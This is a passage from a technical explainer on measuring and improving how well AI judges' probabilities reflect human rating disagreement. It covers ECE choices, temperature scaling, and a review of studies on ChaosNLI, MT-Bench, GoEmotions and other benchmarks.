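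Collecting more ratings from the wrong group makes the error harder to notice. A thousand moderators would put the share at 60%, give or take three percentage points, but that estimate would be precise only for moderators. Reweighting the groups can correct this only if the panel also includes users.

Differences that come from people's values should also recur across items. In the 100-item example, suppose each person labels all 50 of the split items. If the minority on each item is a fresh random 40% of the pool, almost everyone will be in the minority on between 13 and 27 items. If the same people are always in the minority, 40% of raters will be in it on all 50 items and the rest on none. A pattern like the second rules out random slips as the main cause. It could still come from raters who always break ties the same way, so the developer would have to ask those in the minority whether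 they also found the majority's label reasonable.

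## How the choice of gold label changes measured calibration

Whatever makes raters disagree, a developer measuring a judge's calibration has to decide what counts as correct. The developer can compare the judge's probabilities with the majority label or with individual raters' choices, and the two comparisons can rank the same judges in opposite orders.

Three invented judges all pick A on every item in the 100-item example. The exact judge reports the true share of the pool, which is 1 on the unanimous items and 0.6 on the split ones. The certain judge always reports 1, and the flat judge always reports 0.8.

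| Judge | ECE against the pool's majority | ECE against a random rater | Mean distance from the rating distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Flat | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The exact judge and the certain judge swap ranks between the first two columns. Both columns are correct because they refer to different events. But a developer who picks the judge with the lowest ECE against the majority will choose the certain judge, whose confidence scores can't show her that 40% of people disagree with half of its verdicts.

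With a small panel, the result falls in between. Against the majority of three raters, the exact judge has an ECE of 0.024 and the certain judge 0.176. The exact judge has the lower ECE for panels of up to 15 raters, and the certain judge does for panels of 17 or more. Two teams could therefore test the same judges on the same items and recommend different ones only because they hired different numbers of raters.

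The flat judge has an ECE of zero against a random rater only because all its verdicts fall in one bin, where the errors on the unanimous items cancel the errors on the split ones. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a judge can identify which items people disagree on. The distance in the last column does reveal the problem, and the squared error would too.

All of these figures would be noisier in a real test. With a single rating on each of the 100 items, chance alone would give the exact judge an average ECE of about 0.03.

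### The 2022 test on ChaosNLI

In 2022, Baan and colleagues used real ratings to compare a RoBERTa text classifier they had trained on SNLI with an "oracle" that outputs the 100 raters' label shares for each item in the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They also proposed three measures to use in place of ECE.

The first is the entropy error, the entropy of the classifier's prediction minus the entropy of the raters' labels:

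$$\text{EntCE}(x) = H(f(x)) - H(\bar\pi(x))$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the prediction and *π̄*(*x*) is the soft label. A negative value means that the prediction is more concentrated than the human ratings. The measure doesn't depend on which label is most likely, so a prediction of 40/60 on a 60/40 item has an error of zero.

The ranking score is the share of items on which the classifier ranks all the labels in the same order as the raters do. It doesn't measure the size of the probabilities, and all three invented judges would get a perfect score.

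The strictest measure is the distance between the two distributions, which adds up the differences over all the labels and halves the sum:

$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |f_c(x) - \bar\pi_c(x)|$$

The last column of the table above averages this distance over the 100 items.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
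| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mean size of the entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Mean distance from the soft label | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Like the exact judge, it always picks the majority label but with less than full confidence, so its ECE of 0.25 means that, on average, a quarter of an item's raters chose another label. That share is high because Nie and colleagues selected items with close votes. The oracle scores perfectly on the other measures because it copies the ratings it is scored against.

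Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, removed about four fifths of RoBERTa's ECE but only about 15% of its distance from the human distribution. Someone who saw only the ECE would conclude that the problem was nearly solved. The remaining ECE of 0.03 is also a best case, because Baan and colleagues chose the correction that worked best on the test items.

After scaling, fewer individual items had very large errors, but fewer predictions were almost exactly right. To estimate what is achievable, 20 of the 100 votes on each item were used as a forecast of the full set. On a 60/40 item, such a forecast would miss by about 8 percentage points on average. RoBERTa's errors were far larger than those of the 20-vote forecasts, with or without scaling.

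### How temperature scaling works

A classifier computes a raw score *z<sub>c</sub>* for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, the temperature *T*, before this last step:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them further apart. The order of the labels stays the same, so the verdicts don't change. A developer finds *T* by picking the temperature with the best logarithmic score on labelled items that the classifier has not trained on.

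The labels on those items determine whether the correction raises or lowers the classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier gives A a probability of 0.95 on each of the 100 items. Matching random raters would mean lowering that probability to 0.8, which takes a temperature *T* of about 2.1. If the developer instead fits the temperature to the pool's majority labels, all 100 verdicts are correct, so the score keeps improving as *T* falls towards zero and the classifier's confidence approaches 1.

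Real classifiers make mistakes, which stop the temperature from collapsing. They don't remove the bias, though. Suppose there are two labels, the classifier picks the pool's majority label on a share *a* of the items, and the majority averages a share *m* of the pool whether the classifier is right or wrong. If its average confidence is *a*, as calibration against the majority requires, it overstates how often a random rater agrees with it by

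$$a - \bigl[am + (1-a)(1-m)\bigr] = (2a-1)(1-m)$$

Calibrating against the majority label produces an excess of 16 percentage points for a classifier that is right on 90% of items when the majority averages 80% of raters. The excess shrinks as accuracy falls, and reaches zero when the classifier is right half the time.

A single temperature also can't give different items the corrections they need. Suppose a classifier gives its top label 0.99 on the unanimous items and 0.9 on the split ones. Lowering 0.9 to the correct 0.6 takes a temperature of 5.4, which would also lower 0.99 to 0.70. This is probably why Baan and colleagues lost some of their best predictions. They also found that, after scaling, RoBERTa's predictions were more spread out than the human ratings, partly because scaling gave probability to a third label that people rarely chose. A prediction can thus be too spread out overall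 and still give its top label too much probability.

### Fitting the temperature to majority labels or to ratings

Tao and colleagues derive the direction of the bias for a group of ambiguous items. They assume that the majority label has the same share *q* of the pool on every item, with *q* below 1, and that the classifier already gives that label a probability above *q* on each one. On these items, majority labels pull the temperature down and the full label shares pull it up, so the temperature that suits the majority labels is lower than the one that suits the label shares. The result doesn't predict how large the overall ECE will be.

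Their other theoretical claim is that the error grows with the entropy of the ratings, provided that the classifier's confidence is roughly unrelated to that entropy and that the majority share falls as entropy rises. The claim also requires confidence close to 1, which the proof sketch assumes. For example, a classifier that matches the majority label on 80% of items of every kind and always says 0.8 is calibrated against the majority. But its confidence differs from the share of raters who chose its label by an average of 0.32 on unanimous items and only 0.12 on 80/20 items, so its error is smaller where entropy is higher. On real data, Tao and colleagues found that the error rose steadily with entropy for all three classifiers they plotted.

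They demonstrate the bias on artificial data with three clusters of points. Two clusters have unanimous labels, and the middle cluster's labels are split 70/30 between two classes. They trained a small network on majority labels, then fitted a temperature to more majority labels. Fitting the temperature lowered the network's ECE against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised its ECE against sampled ratings from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. Nearly all the remaining error was in the middle cluster. Two other standard corrections, Platt scaling and histogram binning, came within 0.1 percentage points of the same result.

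The artificial network was unusually accurate. On real data, majority labels did improve the ECE against sampled ratings, but not by nearly as much as the ratings themselves. The figures below are percentages for two text classifiers and two image classifiers:

| Classifier and data | No scaling | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to label shares | Fitted to one rating per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
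| RoBERTa-Large, ChaosNLI | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 |
| DeBERTa-v3, ChaosNLI | 35.97 | 11.63 | 3.45 | 3.20 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10H | 4.99 | 4.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

One rating per item is enough here because the developer is estimating only one number, the temperature, from thousands of ratings. A developer with a budget for 3,000 ratings would do better to get one rating on each of 3,000 items than the majority vote of three raters on each of 1,000. But the developer has to pick each item's rater at random from the pool, because labels from a senior adjudicator would calibrate the judge to adjudicators instead.

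A more flexible correction doesn't make up for fitting to the wrong labels. Tao and colleagues also tried replacing the single temperature with a full matrix of weights. When they fitted it to majority labels, it scored 11.55% on RoBERTa-Large, slightly worse than temperature scaling. Fitting it to the label shares instead brought that down to 2.57%.

They suggest that developers who have only majority labels move part of each label's weight to the other options, in proportion to how far the classifier's average confidence falls short of 100%. This brought RoBERTa-Large to 4.16% and DeBERTa-v3 to 2.65% without any extra ratings. The method assumes that the classifier's uncertainty is about as large as the disagreement among people, which may not be true. In eight tests, the improvement over ordinary temperature scaling ranged from 9% to 77%.

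Four of those eight tests used photographs of skin conditions and simulated raters instead of dermatologists. The simulated raters confused diagnoses at fixed rates, so all photographs with the same diagnosis were equally ambiguous. The tests on ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H are better evidence about human raters.

### Two further studies of classifiers

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared the two kinds of fitting in nine configurations: three image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, and three language classifiers on each of the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI. It scored predictions by their squared difference from the label shares, summed over the labels. Fitting to majority labels gave a worse score in all nine configurations, by 0.002 to 0.003 for images and 0.045 to 0.134 for language. Another correction, isotonic regression, gave the same pattern.

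The language figures probably overstate the effect of the labels. Dogah fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set, but fitted the other temperature on half of the CIFAR-10H or ChaosNLI items. Both were then tested on the other half. The two temperatures therefore came from different items as well as different labels, and only one was fitted using the same squared difference as the test.

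The results suggest that something besides the labels affected the comparison between the two temperatures. If only the labels had differed, the majority-label temperature should have given about the best possible ECE against the majority, but it gave the worse ECE of the two in five of the six language configurations. For the smallest language classifier on the MNLI part, the ECE against the majority was 0.241 with the majority-label temperature and 0.041 with the other temperature.

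Dogah also reports that the gap grows with the size of the classifier, but the evidence is weak. On the MNLI part, the gap shrank with size, which Dogah treats as inconclusive because accuracy was only 50% to 53%. On the SNLI part, it grew, but the largest classifier was also by far the least accurate, at 53% compared with 75% for the smallest. All the classifiers are tiny by current standards, with at most 340 million parameters, and Dogah makes no claim about larger ones.

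In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) trained small networks on the same images of handwritten digits, using either the raters' label shares or their majority label. This was a cleaner comparison because the top label stayed the same and only the information about disagreement changed. About six raters saw each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit. The networks trained on label shares were better calibrated, particularly on the difficult images.

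The design matters because the new ratings also changed the top label on about 3% of the ordinary digits and about 33% of a set of artificial blends of two digits. A study that replaces old gold labels with new soft labels would not separate the benefit of correcting labels from the benefit of knowing how people split.

### What this implies for AI judges

All these experiments used classifiers trained for one task, not AI judges. The arithmetic applies to any source of probabilities, so a judge calibrated against majority labels will also tend to overstate how often individual raters agree with it. But the size of the effect may be very different, and the remedy may work less well because many judges give their confidence in words. A stated confidence of 100% corresponds to infinite odds, which no temperature can reduce.

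In *Beyond Correlation* (2024), Elangovan, Xu and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet label each MNLI item 20 times. Krippendorff's alpha across the runs was 0.96. With three possible labels, that means two runs on the same item agreed at least 97% of the time. If a developer used the share of runs that gave the most common label as the judge's confidence, a rough estimate of its average confidence would be at least 0.97.

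That label matched the majority of the five raters on only 82% of items, so the judge's ECE against the majority would be at least about 0.15. A rater picked at random from the panel would have agreed with the label on at most about 78% of items, so the ECE against a random rater would be at least about 0.19. The judge would look overconfident in both cases, and somewhat more so against individual raters, as with the classifiers.

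Elangovan and colleagues did not set out to measure calibration, and their settings excluded the least likely continuations, which made the runs more alike. The model's internal probabilities may therefore have been less extreme than the runs suggest. The estimate also comes from one older model labelling pairs of sentences, a task that is easier to define than choosing between two long answers.

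### Reporting results by level of agreement

An average over all items hides where a judge goes wrong. For the three invented judges, splitting the items into two groups makes the differences obvious. The figures are the judge's confidence minus the share of random raters who agree with it:

| Judge | Unanimous items | 60/40 items |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 |
| Certain | 0 | +0.40 |
| Flat | −0.20 | +0.20 |

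Elangovan and colleagues recommend this kind of breakdown for agreement scores. Across all the MNLI items, Claude 3 Sonnet's alpha with the majority label was 0.72, slightly above the raters' 0.70 with each other, so the judge seems to be as good as a person. The breakdown looks quite different:

| Raters behind the majority label | Share of items | Raters' alpha with each other | Judge's alpha with the majority | Judge matches the majority |
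|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

They conclude that the judge seems to match people mainly because of the items on which people disagree. To show how such items can mislead, they compare two simulated raters with a third labeller that picks at random. When there are two possible labels and the raters disagree, the random labeller agrees with each rater half the time on average, while the raters never agree with each other.

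However, the comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because sorting items by agreement fixes the raters' own score in advance. On items where all five agree, that score has to be 1.00, which no judge could beat. Five new raters would not be unanimous on all the same items, as the ChaosNLI pilot showed. The judge's own error rate is more informative. Claude 3 Sonnet contradicted all five raters on 11% of the unanimous MNLI items and 20% of the unanimous SNLI items, and disagreement in the wider pool of raters can explain very few of those cases.

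The breakdown can also reveal a specific fault. Elangovan and colleagues had Mistral Large rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 and compared its ratings with those of three experts. Its alpha with the median expert rating was 0.55 on the summaries that divided the experts most, but only 0.35 on those where all three agreed. The experts agreed most often on very good and very bad summaries. The model never gave a 1 and rarely gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. It ranked the summaries reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.62 on the unanimous ones, but its scores were too close to the middle of the scale. A developer could try to fix that with a better prompt.

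Choosing between two chatbot answers is closer to what most AI judges do, but there is little data on it. For three pairs of models in the MT-Bench data, GPT-4 matched the majority of at least three raters on 40 of 51 unanimous items (78%) and on 39 of 59 items with 60% to 80% agreement (66%). On one of the three pairs, GPT-4 matched the majority more often on disputed items (16 of 21) than on unanimous ones (8 of 14), though with so few items that could be chance.

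UPHELD, the conversation dataset from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, has far more items. Raters scored whether a model's reply had the same content as a reply by a professional writer. The table shows how well an AI judge agreed with the most common human score:

| Raters behind the most common score | Judge on a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
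| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| Three or four | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The five-point judge hardly improves until the raters are unanimous, and even then its score often differs from theirs. The yes/no judge does better, partly because it has only two options. Asking either judge to explain its answer changed the figures by at most 0.07, usually for the worse.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* concludes that human disagreement is a valid measure of how difficult an item is, but noise in the labels also lowers a judge's agreement with them on disputed items. On a 60/40 item, a judge that always picks the pool's majority would match the majority of a five-person panel only 68% of the time, even if the judge found the item easy. The paper also reports that the correlation between human content scores and ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how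 much of the wording two texts share in the same order, rises from 0.33 on all items to 0.68 on the unanimous ones. ROUGE-L applies the same calculation however difficult the conversation is, so some of the rise probably comes from cleaner labels, or from unanimous scores being more extreme.

A developer breaking down calibration in this way should not use the same ratings to sort the items and to score the judge. Suppose a panel of three people rates each 60/40 item and the exact judge predicts 0.6 for A. By chance, 28% of the panels will be unanimous, and 77% of their ratings will be for A, so the judge will look underconfident on those items. In the panels that split two to one, only 53% of the ratings will be for A, so the judge will look overconfident. The developer can avoid this by sorting the items with some of the raters and scoring the judge with the others, who will choose A 60%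 of the time in both groups.

Elangovan and colleagues also propose a score that needs no gold label for single items. It groups items by their majority label, pools all the human labels in each group, and compares them with the judge's pooled labels using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This works with as few as three raters per item but, like ECE, it can miss errors on single items. If the invented judges drew their labels at random with the probabilities they report, the flat judge and the exact judge would both score a perfect 0, and the certain judge 0.11. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that pooling can hide such errors, and recommend also reporting results by level of agreement.

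### What a calibration report has to state

An ECE of 0.20 could describe any of the three invented judges, so a report of a judge's calibration should give enough detail for a reader to know what the number means. Leaving out any of the following can change the conclusion:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The event that the probability refers to | The certain judge has an ECE of 0 for the pool's majority and 0.20 for a random rater |
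| The number of raters per item, and how their labels were merged | The exact judge has an ECE of 0 against one rater, 0.024 against the majority of three and about 0.19 against the majority of 101 |
| The pool | If all doctors and 20% of laypeople choose A, a forecast of 0.6 fits an even mix of the two but is 40 points off for either group |
| The measure | The flat judge has an ECE of 0 against a random rater but is 20 points away from the true share on every item |

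The report should also explain how the developer obtained the probabilities, because the confidence a judge states can differ widely from the share of repeated runs in which it gives the same answer. If she adjusted the probabilities with a temperature, the report should say which labels and items she fitted it to. A summary might read: "The judge's probabilities come from its internal scores and predict the choice of one randomly selected customer. On 2,000 items with one rating each, the ECE was 0.04. On another 200 items with 50 ratings each, the mean distance between the probabilities and the customers' label shares was 0.11. It was 0.05 on items where at least 90% of customers agreed and 0.16 on the rest."

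## Whether AI judges can predict human disagreement

A judge can report how people split only if it can identify the items they disagree on. Most judges already produce a spread, either as probabilities over the possible scores or as different answers on repeated runs. A developer could use that spread without further training if it were wide where people disagree and narrow where they agree, but so far it seems to match human disagreement only weakly.

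Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on the 961 MT-Bench items that had more than one human judgment. They calculated the standard deviation of the judge's probabilities and of the human judgments for each item, then the rank correlation between the two across items. The correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, depending on the prompt. For Llama, it was between 0.14 and 0.24 when the model scored the answers, and about zero when it picked the better answer directly.

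They also used 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rate each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The correlations were:

| Attribute | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The judges gave all five scores in one run, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the early scores had made the judges more certain of the last two. But the average spread was about the same for every attribute, which leaves the zeros unexplained.

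Small panels lower all these correlations. The 961 MT-Bench items have about 2.6 human judgments each, so raters will often agree by chance on an item that divides the pool. In the 100-item example, a judge that identified the split items perfectly would correlate only 0.56 with the observed disagreement between two raters, and 0.75 with three. GPT-4o's 0.27 is still far below both figures.

Predicting a spread of ratings can be better than predicting a single score, even when the spread doesn't show which answers people disagree on. On HelpSteer2, GPT-4o's full set of probabilities was closer to the human ratings than its single most likely score was for all five attributes, including complexity and verbosity, where its spread did not track how much raters disagreed. On the MT-Bench pairs, the full set of probabilities brought little improvement.

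### A test on emotion labels

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, a task on which people disagree a lot. The data came from GoEmotions, which has 28 labels and three to five raters per comment. Four language models with no special training labelled each of 2,000 comments 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. For comparison, the test included a small RoBERTa classifier trained on GoEmotions.

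To measure how far a model's label shares *q* were from the raters' shares *p*, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares both distributions with their midpoint *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no label in common. They also calculated the rank correlation between the entropy of the model's labels and the entropy of the raters' labels:

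| Model | Mean divergence | After the best correction | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.491 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.518 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.500 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 0.299 | not tried | 0.47 |

The untrained models' correlations are close to those on MT-Bench, although the models, task and measure of spread differ. RoBERTa's correlation is twice as high, so the comments contain information about whether people will disagree. This result would overstate RoBERTa's advantage if its training data included some of the 2,000 comments.

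Much of the divergence was unrelated to predicting disagreement. On comments where all the raters chose the same emotion, the untrained models still had a mean divergence of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the four models chose "disapproval" too often, by 16 to 27 percentage points, and "neutral" too rarely. They did best on emotions with telltale words, such as gratitude and love, and worst on those a reader has to infer, such as approval and realisation.

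The corrections in the table adjust a model's label shares after the model has produced them. Inoshita and colleagues tried temperature scaling, subtracting each label's average excess over the raters' share, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from the model's share for a label to the raters' share. Isotonic regression worked best for three models, cutting their divergence by 12% to 14%, but it made Qwen3-8B slightly worse. The best corrected model was still much further from the raters than RoBERTa was.

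The averages don't describe ordinary Reddit comments, because the sample was designed to overrepresent the extremes. In a quarter of its comments, no two raters shared a label, compared with 6% of comments in the whole collection. No model could reach zero error either when only three to five people choose among 28 labels.

### Why repeated answers are not like a crowd

Forty runs of one judge are not equivalent to 40 raters, because the amount of variation between runs depends on the temperature, a setting with no human counterpart. Suppose a judge choosing between two answers gives answer A a probability of 0.6. At a temperature of 1, it picks A in 60% of runs. At 0.5 it picks A in 69% of them, at 2 in 55%, and at 0 in all of them, though the item and the people rating it haven't changed.

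A developer could choose a temperature that gives the right amount of variation on average, but that wouldn't concentrate the variation on the items where human raters disagree. When Inoshita and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's temperature from 0 to 1, its divergence fell slightly, from 0.575 to 0.554, and its entropy correlation stayed at about 0.21. Qwen3-8B's correlation rose more, from 0.11 to 0.21, but most of that increase had occurred by a temperature of 0.3.

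Every run of a judge uses the same model, and its answers can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with why people disagree. One is the order of the answers. When Li and colleagues asked untrained Qwen-2.5-7B how likely B was to be better, it favoured the same answer in both orders only half the time. Another is a habit with numbers. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 99 in Wang and colleagues' tests, it gave a typical multiple of five a probability of 0.036 and the numbers next to it only 0.002. The resulting distribution has many peaks, but they don't represent camps of opinion. (Human raters like round numbers too, so this habit might even improve the match on such a scale.)

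When an AI judge writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer, a single run hides some of the variation in its judgments. Suppose half the arguments it might write would make it nearly certain that answer A is better, and the other half would make it nearly certain of B. Any single run will look confident, and only many runs would reveal the even split. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write one explanation before picking the better MT-Bench answer, its average standard deviation fell from 0.114 to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its correlation with human disagreement fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

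Sampling more explanations from an AI judge doesn't by itself ensure that it predicts disagreement well. Li and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B reason and vote repeatedly, and used the share of votes to predict how raters would split. Going from 10 votes to 30 lowered the mean squared error only from 0.125 to 0.122. Asking the model to reason once and then state a probability worked better, with an error of 0.107, so a judge can predict disagreement among raters without varying its own answers.

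### Training a judge on rating shares

Chen and colleagues train the judge itself to output the shares in which people rated each item. Their main training score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human shares *p* to the judge's probabilities *q*:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Like the logarithmic score, KL divergence penalizes false certainty heavily. If 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose B, the divergence is 0.10 for a judge that gives A a probability of 0.8, but 1.18 for one that gives it 0.99. KL divergence gets 80% of the weight in training. The other 20% goes to predicting the majority label, which makes training more stable.

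To help the judge tolerate the sampling noise of small panels, the training method also shifts the human shares before each update, within a set limit, in the direction that makes the judge's prediction fit them worst. With two labels and the largest limit tested, this can move a unanimous item as far as an 82/18 split.

The table gives the KL divergence for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out items from SNLI, MNLI, MT-Bench and SummEval, a collection of rated summaries:

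| Training | SNLI | MNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.08 | 1.77 | 4.94 | 3.36 |
| On majority labels | 0.715 | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.833 |
| On rating shares, without the shifts | 0.334 | 0.271 | 0.639 | 0.831 |
| On rating shares, with the shifts | 0.324 | 0.243 | 0.525 | 0.675 |

Training on majority labels already removes most of the divergence. Training on rating shares then brings a large further gain on the sentence pairs, though it barely changes how often the judge picks the majority label. But on MT-Bench, the data closest to what AI judges usually do, the shares alone add nothing, and the whole gain comes from the shifts.

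The likely reason is that 853 of the 1,814 MT-Bench items have only one human judgment, by Wang and colleagues' count, so the majority label and the rating shares are the same for those items. The shifts may help mainly by making the judge less certain. A simpler correction might also do this, but Chen and colleagues compare their method only with untrained judges and with judges trained on majority labels.

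The SummEval figures also call for caution. The dataset has ratings from experts and crowdworkers, but Lyu and colleagues excluded the crowdworkers' ratings because all five were identical copies in 807 of 1,600 records and their averages did not correlate with the experts'. If the training shares included those ratings, the judge partly learned to reproduce a fault in the data.

The judge's written explanation supports only one sampled verdict, a further drawback that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that predicts a 60/40 split in favor of A will explain why A is better, but not why 40% of people would choose B.

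### Many items with one label, or fewer with ten

Most existing datasets have one rating per item, so they contain no shares to train on. Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. The judge reasons in writing and states a probability *p* that B is better. It then receives the reward

$$R = 1-(p-y)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 if the rater preferred B and 0 otherwise. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so over many ratings the best policy is to state the true share.

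They compared two ways of spending 50,000 labels. One was to train by reinforcement on 50,000 items with a single label each. The other was to collect ten labels on each of 5,000 items and train the judge to write out the observed share. The table shows the mean squared error against the shares of ten labels on new items. Its square root gives a rough idea of how far off a prediction was:

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Typical miss for Gemma | Qwen-2.5-7B |
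|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.126 | 35 points | 0.182 |
| Probabilities of "A" and "B", no training | 0.116 | 34 points | 0.178 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.084 | 29 points | 0.117 |
| 5,000 items with ten labels | 0.097 | 31 points | 0.114 |
| 50,000 items with one label | 0.076 | 28 points | 0.089 |

Training on the 50,000 single labels gave better results on both models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of items. They may be right, but the training method changed along with the labels. A judge trained to write out "0.7" gets little credit for writing "0.6", because that training treats numbers as pieces of text, whereas the squared-error reward penalizes 0.6 only slightly. A test of variety alone would use the same reward in both cases.

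Temperature scaling achieved about four fifths of Gemma's improvement over its raw probabilities and about two thirds of Qwen's. But reinforcement learning also raised Gemma's agreement with the majority label from 81% to 87%, which temperature scaling cannot do. Training also made each model favour the same answer in both presentation orders about 90% of the time.

Even the best judge's predictions were off by 28 percentage points. Chance differences between panels of ten raters explain little of this, because they add at most 0.025 to the squared error, and that much only on items where raters split evenly.

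A more serious limitation is that all these labels came from Gemini-2.5-Flash and its personas, not from people. The judges therefore learned to predict how one model's answers split when it was asked repeatedly. Personas make those answers more varied, but the experiment can't show that the answers vary where people's would.

Li and colleagues tested the trained judges on 1,000 human-labelled items from the PandaLM dataset. Gemma matched the majority of three experts 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That is a good result for a small model, but it provides no evidence about how well the judges predict human splits, because it only measures agreement with the majority label.

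### Correcting the output or the hidden state

Some methods, such as the one in *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues, 2026), adjust the judge's predictions without changing its parameters. This method starts from probabilities that the judge outputs as text. According to Lyu and colleagues, it sorts items into three groups by the entropy of those probabilities, and a small neural network for each group learns to convert them into the human shares. Confident and unconfident predictions can then get different corrections, which a single temperature can't provide.

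A more established method, Dirichlet calibration, applies a matrix of weights *W* and a set of constants *b* to the logarithms of the judge's probabilities *q*:

$$\hat p=\text{softmax}(W\ln q+b)$$

On a five-point scale, it has 30 learned parameters. Unlike a temperature, it can make a particular score more likely on every item, so it can correct a judge that almost never gives a 5.

Any correction of this kind has the same limit. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 on all 100 items in the example, no function of its output can separate the unanimous items from the split ones. The judge may still have internal information about the difference that its output doesn't show.

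Lyu and colleagues try to recover such information with a method they call Human-Residual Steering. A language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates layer by layer before it answers. They add a correction to the hidden state *h* at one layer:

$$h'(x)=h(x)+\alpha\,V a(x)$$

The columns of *V* are a few directions, usually eight. For item *x*, *a*(*x*) sets how far to move along each one, and *α* sets the overall strength. A linear function calculates *a*(*x*) from the hidden state and the judge's original scores, so new items need no human ratings. Training adjusts only the directions and this function.

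For numerical ratings, they train with the ranked probability score, which accounts for the order of the scores. If a rater gives a 5, a judge that put all its probability on 4 gets a penalty of 1, and one that put it all on 1 gets a penalty of 4. The logarithmic score would penalize both mistakes equally.

### Fourteen benchmarks

Lyu and colleagues compare all these approaches using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (with natural logarithms) and ranges from 0 to 0.83. A judge that is certain of A is 0.40 away from a pool of raters split 60/40 and 0.34 away from one split 70/30. These figures cannot be compared with the divergences in the emotion study, where the 60/40 case would score 0.24.

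The 14 benchmarks come from eight collections of data, and several are different criteria for the same texts. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the mean distances were:

| Method | All 14 benchmarks | ChaosNLI | Consistency of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.565 | 0.371 | 0.772 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.220 | 0.622 |
| Steindl and colleagues' method | 0.449 | 0.227 | 0.539 |
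| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.214 | 0.209 |
| Steering the hidden state | 0.352 | 0.198 | 0.159 |
| Fine-tuning, as in Chen and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.184 | 0.179 |

Lyu and colleagues reconstructed the methods in two of the rows because neither Steindl's group nor Chen's had released code. They also gave Steindl's method the judge's internal probabilities instead of stated ones. Using the logarithms of those probabilities improved its score to 0.396, so the 0.449 may be due more to the inputs than to the method.

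Steering beat every output correction on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, but Dirichlet calibration, a much simpler method, achieved 88% of the improvement. The last column suggests that a method can improve by learning how common each rating is, without learning which items people disagree about. About 85% of the human ratings for the consistency of summaries are 5s, and the untrained judge's predictions were far from that pattern, so a method can improve greatly there just by learning that most ratings are 5s.

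Eleven of the benchmarks have only about three raters per item, which adds noise to these results. A judge that reported a 60/40 split exactly would still be 0.20 away from a three-person panel on average, so part of the remaining 0.35 is noise that no judge could predict. Lyu and colleagues also used the test ratings themselves to find the best correction for each item, which brought the mean distance down to 0.179. That result looks better than it should because the correction could fit the noise in each panel's ratings.

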